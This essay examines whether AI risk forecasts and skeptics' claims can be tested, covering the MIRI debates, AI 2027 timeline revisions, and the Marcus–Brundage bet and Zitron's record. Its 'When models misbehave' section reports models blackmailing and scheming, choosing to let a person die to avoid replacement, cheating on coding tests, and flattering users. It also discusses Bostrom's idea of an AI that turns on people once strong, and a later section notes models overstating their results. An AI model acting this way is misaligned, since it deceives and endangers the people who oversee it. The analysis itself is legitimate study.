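Yudkowsky's general defence against the demand for earlier predictions is that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. Barnett called this a cop-out in the online discussion of *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, a statement of the institute's plans, and other participants defended it with examples. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute may decay at any moment, but the chance that it survives for an hour is one in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. People can't predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish, but they can predict that it will beat a human opponent.

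These examples show that the defence can be sound, but each is backed by independent evidence about the endpoint. Physicists have measured half-lives, and Stockfish has a long record of wins. Barnett asked for a comparable reason to expect one particular outcome from AI. He also thought the chess comparison assumed much of what is in dispute: that AIs will act as a single player against a united humanity, that they will want to win, and that winning means killing everyone.

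Someone who can predict an endpoint can usually predict some of the path to it. If a radioactive isotope has a half-life of one minute, a physicist can predict that about 500 of 1,000 atoms will be left after one minute and 250 after two. As one participant in the MIRI discussion pointed out, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky before the impact, even without knowing its colour. Forecasts of the climate in 2100 come with forecasts for 2040 and 2070.

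Barnett answers the endpoint defence by pointing to the pessimists' confidence. He understood several people at MIRI to put the chance of extinction this century above 80 per cent unless the world pauses AI development, while his own estimate was below 20 per cent. He argued that a model good enough to justify their figure should also yield some prediction about earlier events that their opponents would not make. Some pessimists reply that they can predict little because nobody understands how advanced AI will work, and that this is why they are worried. That is a fair argument for taking the risk seriously, but it gives little support for putting the chance of extinction above 80 per cent.

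### Is falsifiability symmetric?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who shares many of MIRI's worries, gave a different defence in the same discussion, arguing that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. If a pessimist and an optimist expect the same events until shortly before the predicted catastrophe, nothing that happens earlier can favour either theory. The optimist's theory is then just as untestable as the pessimist's, so it is a mistake to call one unfalsifiable and conclude that the other is true.

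Another participant, Martin Randall, objected that a theory can be unfalsifiable on its own. A theory on which the sky may be any colour rules out no colour, whatever it is compared with. This is Popper's notion of empirical content, and it explains what is wrong with a theory that fits everything. Kokotajlo's notion is closer to Lakatos's demand for novel predictions, and it explains why a quiet decade might not refute the pessimists.

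Whether a year without catastrophe counts against the pessimists' theory depends on when they expect the danger to begin. Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent a year, and an optimist puts it at almost nothing. Each quiet year then multiplies the odds in favour of the pessimist's view by about 0.95, or about 0.60 over ten years. If the pessimist expects a catastrophe only after AI becomes able to overpower humanity, the quiet years before that point leave the odds unchanged.

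The symmetry between the two theories is a reply to one bad argument against the pessimists, but it doesn't justify confidence in their view. If the evidence so far favours neither theory, a high probability of catastrophe has to rest on theoretical argument or an initial judgement of what is likely. Kokotajlo also pointed out that pessimists had been right to expect powerful AI when most people dismissed the idea. That favours them over the people who dismissed it, but not over Barnett, who also expects powerful AI and disagrees about what it will do.

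Barnett told Kokotajlo that he would not call his views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had repeatedly published detailed predictions for the next few years.

### A forecast that moved in both directions

The best known of those predictions is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI learns to do a software engineer's job in 2027 and, in one of the two endings, later kills everyone. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Kokotajlo said their forecasts were already later than 2027 when they published the scenario, and were now "a bit longer still".

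Then the forecasts moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, forecasts when AI will reach a milestone called Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he gives the milestone a 50% chance of being reached, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. His co-author Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

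Most of the reasons came from data. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. After METR revised its method and tested new models, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how fast this length doubles from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also made a looser change. He had thought an Automated Coder would need to succeed at 80 per cent of tasks that take a person three years, but he reduced this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a steady doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of the whole shift.

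In August 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts slightly earlier again and added two new methods, one simple enough to work through with a calculator. It takes the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, subtracts one, and assumes that the result doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2, the doubling time at 5 months, and the speed-up needed for an Automated Coder at 20. The result must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, until about May 2028. On the same figures the speed-up should exceed 6 by August 2027, so a lower speed-up at that point would count against the method well before the milestone is due.

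The starting figure is uncertain, however. METR measured a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought this was too low because keen users of AI were less likely to join its study. Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at 4 in an internal survey. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would delay the milestone by about a year.

The August forecast was still the latest from the AI Futures Project in late November. The group had published its model, explained each change, and revised in both directions. It also listed failures, including its prediction that China would have merged its AI projects by mid-2026. Two of its choices deserve watching. After its measure of public attention to AI produced its worst miss, the group wondered whether it should have used a different one. It also decided that all its forecasts would now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically possible. Government restrictions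 could therefore excuse a late arrival, but an ordinary slowdown in research could not. Because the group announced this condition before needing it, the condition limits the forecast rather than explaining away a failure.

All of this tests predictions about how fast AI will become capable. Even a perfect forecast of when capable AI will arrive wouldn't show whether it would want to harm anyone.

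### When models misbehave

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence about what AIs want. In an online supplement to their book they list six kinds of case:

- Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and scheming.
- Several models chose to let a person die to avoid being replaced, in a scenario that Anthropic had invented.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
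- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users towards delusion or suicide.

They argue that one would expect this if training gives AIs "alien drives", but not if AIs are easy to make nice. Duncan Sabien, who shares MIRI's view, says that its researchers had warned for years about deception, hacking and unintended drives. A model that cheats by making a test pass without solving the problem is doing what the wish-granting device did in Yudkowsky's 2007 parable. On this point, MIRI's old parables look better than they did in 2023, when GPT-4 seemed to have made them outdated.

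Barnett and colleagues reply that every item on the list is human behaviour, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler himself was human. They take the cases as evidence for "human drives", and add that such behaviour is rare. S.K., who published a line-by-line answer to their essay, points to GPT-4o's fixation on spirals, which S.K. considers alien. S.K. also argues that almost no ordinary person would respond to an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims by role-playing as Hitler, as Grok did.

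Barnett and colleagues do not specify what behaviour they would accept as alien, and people have misbehaved in so many ways that "human drives" could explain nearly any misconduct. "Alien drives" is hardly more precise if it covers both flattery and blackmail. Before the next models appear, either side could strengthen its position by naming a kind of misbehaviour that its explanation rules out.

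The pessimists also have to explain why most conversations with AI go well. Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence", because companies train them to sound friendly whatever is going on inside. Barnett and his co-authors answer that the same reasoning could lead one to suspect a colleague who brings in home-made cookies of planning to poison the office. This raises the fourth question, since the pessimists count bad behaviour as evidence for their theory but discount good behaviour.

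Pessimists can reasonably give a bad result more weight than a good one. Suppose a model with friendly drives would misbehave in 1 per cent of tests and one with alien drives in 5 per cent. A single bad result multiplies the odds in favour of alien drives by 5, while a single good one lowers them by only 4 per cent. But 39 good results cancel one bad one. The pessimists can fairly object that a million chats with one model are not a million independent tests, because the same training shaped them all. But they cannot treat good behaviour as no evidence unless they think alien drives would produce it just as often as friendly ones. In that case bad behaviour would be no evidence either, and the six cases would not support them.

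The fact that no AI has been caught plotting to kill everyone is weaker evidence against the pessimists' theory than it seems. S.K. points out that no current model could take over or survive without people, so it would gain nothing by trying. This explanation predates current models. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how an AI might behave well while weak and turn on people once it was strong. But the explanation includes no stated level of ability at which good behaviour would start to count against the theory.

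Barnett and colleagues suggest where to look for a test of the pessimists' theory. They expect a long period in which AIs can resist control in some situations but not in others, much as Microsoft is hard to shut down but cannot conquer the world. They think developers will find and fix problems during that period, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that fixes which work on a weak AI may fail on the first one strong enough to take over. But if alien drives are common, some AIs of intermediate ability should resist control when doing so would serve those drives, and should do so more often as they become more capable. If pessimists accept that prediction, evidence could count against their theory before any catastrophe.

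## The charge that AI skeptics change the test once machines pass it

AI skeptics think current AI methods are much less capable, or will prove much less useful, than their promoters say. Their opponents accuse them of moving the goalposts. According to this charge, a skeptic offers some task as a test of understanding, then says after a machine does it that the task never required understanding.

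The dispute has the same structure as the planetary cases. The theory T is that machines of a certain kind do not understand anything, and the auxiliary assumption A is that nothing can do the task without understanding. Together they imply that such a machine will fail the task. When it passes, the skeptic keeps T and drops A, which is an ad hoc rescue if the machine's success is the only reason for dropping A.

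Skeptics sometimes change the test for a reason other than saving their theory. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could only play chess, which gave people a reason to stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence.

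Recent models have passed hard tests very quickly. When the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, which covers many academic subjects, Phan and colleagues (January 2025) reported a best score of 8 per cent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) gave a score of 74.2 per cent for Fable 5.2. The comparisons are not exact, since Epoch had revised its problems and Fable 5.2 used tools. Even so, anyone who thought in early 2025 that such questions would defeat AI for many years now has to explain these scores.

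### Gary Marcus and the class of failures

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is probably the skeptic who hears this charge most often. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (2020), he listed simple questions that OpenAI's GPT-2 got wrong. It answered "seventeen" when he asked how many frogs were on a log if there were six, two left and three joined. It also gave the wrong location for clothes that had been left at a dry cleaner's. Later models answer both questions easily. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis found new mistakes in GPT-3, and later models stopped making many of those too.

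Marcus replied that each question only illustrated a class of failures, such as errors in reasoning about physical objects or social situations, or in keeping track of people and things. This is a reasonable reply for any test. A teacher who asks one question about fractions wants to know whether the pupil understands fractions, and a pupil who has memorised the answer has not shown that. Marcus and Davis had sorted GPT-3's mistakes into such classes in 2020, before later models corrected those mistakes, so Marcus did not invent the reply afterwards.

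A critic who can keep asking questions will nearly always find another failure. If a model gets 20 per cent of the questions in some class wrong, 14 questions give a better than 95 per cent chance of at least one mistake. If the error rate falls to 1 per cent, 300 questions give the same chance. The critic can still publish a new mistake, even though the model now makes them one-twentieth as often. Only the error rate on a fair sample would show whether the class is still hard.

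Marcus could make the reply testable by defining a class of questions before the next models appear. Other people would write several hundred new questions to a fixed rule, keep them private, and give them to ordinary adults and the models. He would then say what score he expects the models to stay below, and until when. If the models matched the adults, he would have to give up his claim about that class, and he could not dismiss their correct answers as luck while treating their mistakes as proof. Without some such limit, the reply does badly on the third and fourth questions for any repair, which concern what limits its use and whether its defender applies it both ways.

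### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus has made more definite commitments elsewhere. For 2024 he predicted that GPT-5 would either not appear or disappoint, when many people thought it was imminent, and OpenAI did not release it until August 2025. On 30 December 2024 he made a public bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks:

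| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn a new video game within hours and solve puzzles in it |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries; turn published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check |

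Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027. Marcus would therefore still win if AI could do everything except the books, screenplays and discoveries. A panel acceptable to both men will decide, and it may count a task that nobody has attempted if a system could do it at modest cost.

If Marcus loses he gives $2,000 to charity, and if Brundage loses he gives $20,000. For the bet to be worth making, Brundage needs to be about 91 per cent sure of winning, while Marcus needs to give himself only a 9 per cent chance. Taking the bet is therefore weak evidence of Marcus's confidence, as the two men pointed out in an update. He was also the favourite in January 2025, when 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* together gave him an 83 per cent chance. He took a greater risk when he forecast that no single system would solve more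 than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, a prediction recorded in *2025 in AI predictions*.

The two men did change one test after announcing it. The mathematician Daniel Litt objected to the task about proofs, so they limited it to papers that rely mainly on results already available in computer-checkable form. To pass, a system must convert 20 out of 20 such papers. They disclosed the change, which made the task easier for AI.

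The bet is still open. Marcus, who is a party to it, wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (September 2026) that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". That count already needs rechecking. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, was ready a day after the models found the proof. This is only one proof, not 20, but AI may well be able to do the tenth task already. The judges may also have to decide whether a mathematical result of that importance counts as a Nobel-caliber discovery.

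### The financial argument

Marcus also argues that generative AI will be a financial disappointment. This would look like a retreat if he had first argued it after models began passing his tests. *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) dates the warning to August 2023, and the article it cites, "What if Generative AI turned out to be a Dud?", is from 13 August of that year. Models had already answered his GPT-2 questions by then, so the argument may have been partly a response to his early failures. But he cannot have invented it to explain the later ones, because he had not yet made the bet, and the steep rises on FrontierMath and *Humanity's Last Exam* were still to come.

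It also had consequences of its own. In his next article, Marcus predicted that companies using similar methods and data would be unable to keep a technical lead, that OpenAI would lose its advantage, and that price wars would make profits hard to earn. One company pulling far ahead would have counted against him, but several now compete at the top.

Marcus admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. On 13 November 2026 he thought the bubble was finally popping, because Nvidia's shares had fallen 29 per cent in six months, and he wrote that Anthropic would be lucky to go public at $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026) reported that the shares rose 17 per cent on their first day, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, so the offer price implied almost exactly $1.5 trillion. By 4 December the shares stood about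 45 per cent above the offer price, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, December 2026). This rise is evidence against Marcus's argument if November's falling prices were evidence for it.

Marcus's argument is weak on timing, because he says he could never tell when investors would change their minds. A crash in 2030 would fit it as well as one in 2026. A crash would also be weak evidence about AI's capability, since a technology can work well and still lose money for its investors.

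### Ed Zitron's predictions

Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and writes a popular newsletter attacking the AI industry, has made bolder claims than Marcus. The programmer Dan Luu checked them in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* (2026). Luu had seen a Reddit user's list of Zitron's failures and thought it might be biased, so he asked ChatGPT for a list of predictions without asking for right or wrong ones. He read or skimmed the posts it linked to and removed predictions that ChatGPT had misread, that were unfalsifiable, or that were bound to come true. Of the rest, he scored only those that had come due.

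Luu found Zitron "wrong on roughly everything". In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22 per cent in 2025. He said Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the company's chief executive should be fired, but Gemini reached 750 million. *Ed Zitron’s AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) quotes two more examples. Zitron thought the AI coding company Cursor could not plausibly sell for as much as $10 billion, but it sold for $60 billion. He also expected the AI bubble to burst by the second quarter of 2026.

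Luu had a good reason to leave out predictions that were bound to come true, though doing so could look unfair because it removes some of Zitron's successes. Zitron had written, for example, that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Such predictions can make a poor forecaster look good on the Brier score, a common measure of forecasting that averages the squared gap between each stated probability and what happened. Lower scores are better. Someone who makes nine trivial predictions and one badly wrong one, all at 99.9 per cent confidence, scores about 0.10, while someone who says 50 per cent every time scores 0.25.

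A single reader who already knows the outcomes can misjudge vague statements. Luu expected his review to contain several errors and corrected one after a reader pointed out that a prediction he had applied to GPT-5 was probably about GPT-4.5. He also treated Zitron's insults as statements of near-certainty, although Zitron had given no probabilities. These problems matter less because the misses were not narrow.

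Zitron's defenders mostly told Luu that he had never made the claims, that he would be proved right later, or that AI's promoters had been wrong too. A commenter whom Tsai quotes makes a better defence, arguing that cheaper models may take the leading companies' customers and that data centre construction may outpace demand. Both could happen without making the failed predictions true. In *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?*, Nick Heer complains that the media keep choosing Zitron to speak for skeptics when more careful ones are available. That is a good reason not to judge other skeptics by his record.

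Zitron's response to his failed predictions is more relevant to the charge of ad hoc rescue. Luu found that most of the predictions Zitron made after November 2025 were impossible to falsify or not yet due. Zitron wrote that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time". A prediction without a date is harder to refute because it rules out fewer outcomes. Optimists move deadlines too. Marcus points out that Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any human by about the end of 2025, and now predicts that AI will be superhuman at every digital task by the end of 2027.

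In IT Brew's *Ed Zitron on AI bubbles, government subsidies, and more*, Zitron also said that models could do basically the same things as a year earlier, though they might be better at coding, and that companies rigged benchmarks by training models to do well on them. Companies have an obvious motive to do this, so the suspicion was reasonable beforehand. It can also be tested, because it implies that models should not improve on problems whose answers nobody could have put in the training data. The local smoothing conjecture was such a problem, because no proof existed. A skeptic who still thinks that benchmarks are rigged would at least have to stop citing the ones on which models do badly.

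The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* describes how Zitron went on to allege fraud after his claims that companies were not using AI and that it would not become more efficient had failed. Fraud is testable, and in one attempt to find it, Zitron estimated Anthropic's 2025 revenue from a spreadsheet. The total seemed to show that something was wrong with the company's figures, but the journalist Timothy B. Lee found that Zitron had left out the first ten days of February, counted the first ten days of March twice, and treated two months in the autumn as one. Correcting these mistakes removed the discrepancy.

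### When a harder test is legitimate

When a machine passes a test, people sometimes learn that the test measured less than they thought. The essay *Summits and Goalposts* uses Lakatos's distinction to separate such discoveries from excuses. A skeptic can legitimately demand a harder test if it is built from a positive account of the ability in question, but merely denying that the last success counted adds nothing.

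The essay's example is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, and built the first test to measure it. Models at first scored about 5 per cent, and OpenAI's o3 reached about 80 per cent in late 2024. On the second version, models came close to human scores after about a year. The third, released in March 2026, requires models to explore an unfamiliar environment and work out the goal. That spring GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent, though stronger models have since appeared.

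Chollet's definition predates all of these successes, and each new version of the test gives AI developers a public result to aim for. But low scores when a test launches are weak evidence for the theory behind it, because designers look for puzzles that current models can't solve. A stronger prediction would be that models that pass one version will still learn slowly in another setting that nobody chose for its difficulty. People should also take the same tests. If a person's success counts as evidence of intelligence, a skeptic needs a reason for treating a machine's identical success differently.

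The essay gives an example of such a reason from friendship. A student who had made friends online, by text alone, realised after thinking about AI companions that these friendships had always carried the expectation that the friends would meet if one travelled near the other. Nobody had stated this condition before chatbots made it relevant, but the student would have been hurt if a human friend had come to town and not got in touch. The condition therefore has support apart from the wish to exclude machines.

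### Checkable and open-ended work

A more general explanation of the benchmark results is that AI has become very good at work whose results are easy to check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. They also call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. There was reason to expect the difference before the latest scores came in, because developers can train a model by rewarding correct answers, which is much easier when a computer can check the answers.

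In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they had already been exposed to the method.

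This fits the idea that AI is weaker at open-ended research, but Epoch could still check the result by measuring how well each method worked, even though it could not check the process of finding one. The difficulty may lie in having a good new idea, or in learning from slow and expensive experiments. Anyone who cites the study to support the distinction between open-ended and checkable tasks should therefore classify this task as open-ended now, and not call it checkable once a model succeeds.

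METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) rules out the strongest version of the claim, that AI is stuck on open-ended work. METR found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks as well as on those with checkable answers. On new checkable tasks, public models could complete about half of those that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The gap between the two kinds of task could still be growing if models are improving faster on the checkable ones. To find out, researchers would have to choose a set of open-ended tasks in advance and have experts grade work by people and by successive models without knowing which was which. If the models' grades caught up with the people's as quickly as their scores on checkable tasks had, the distinction between checkable and open-ended work would have failed.
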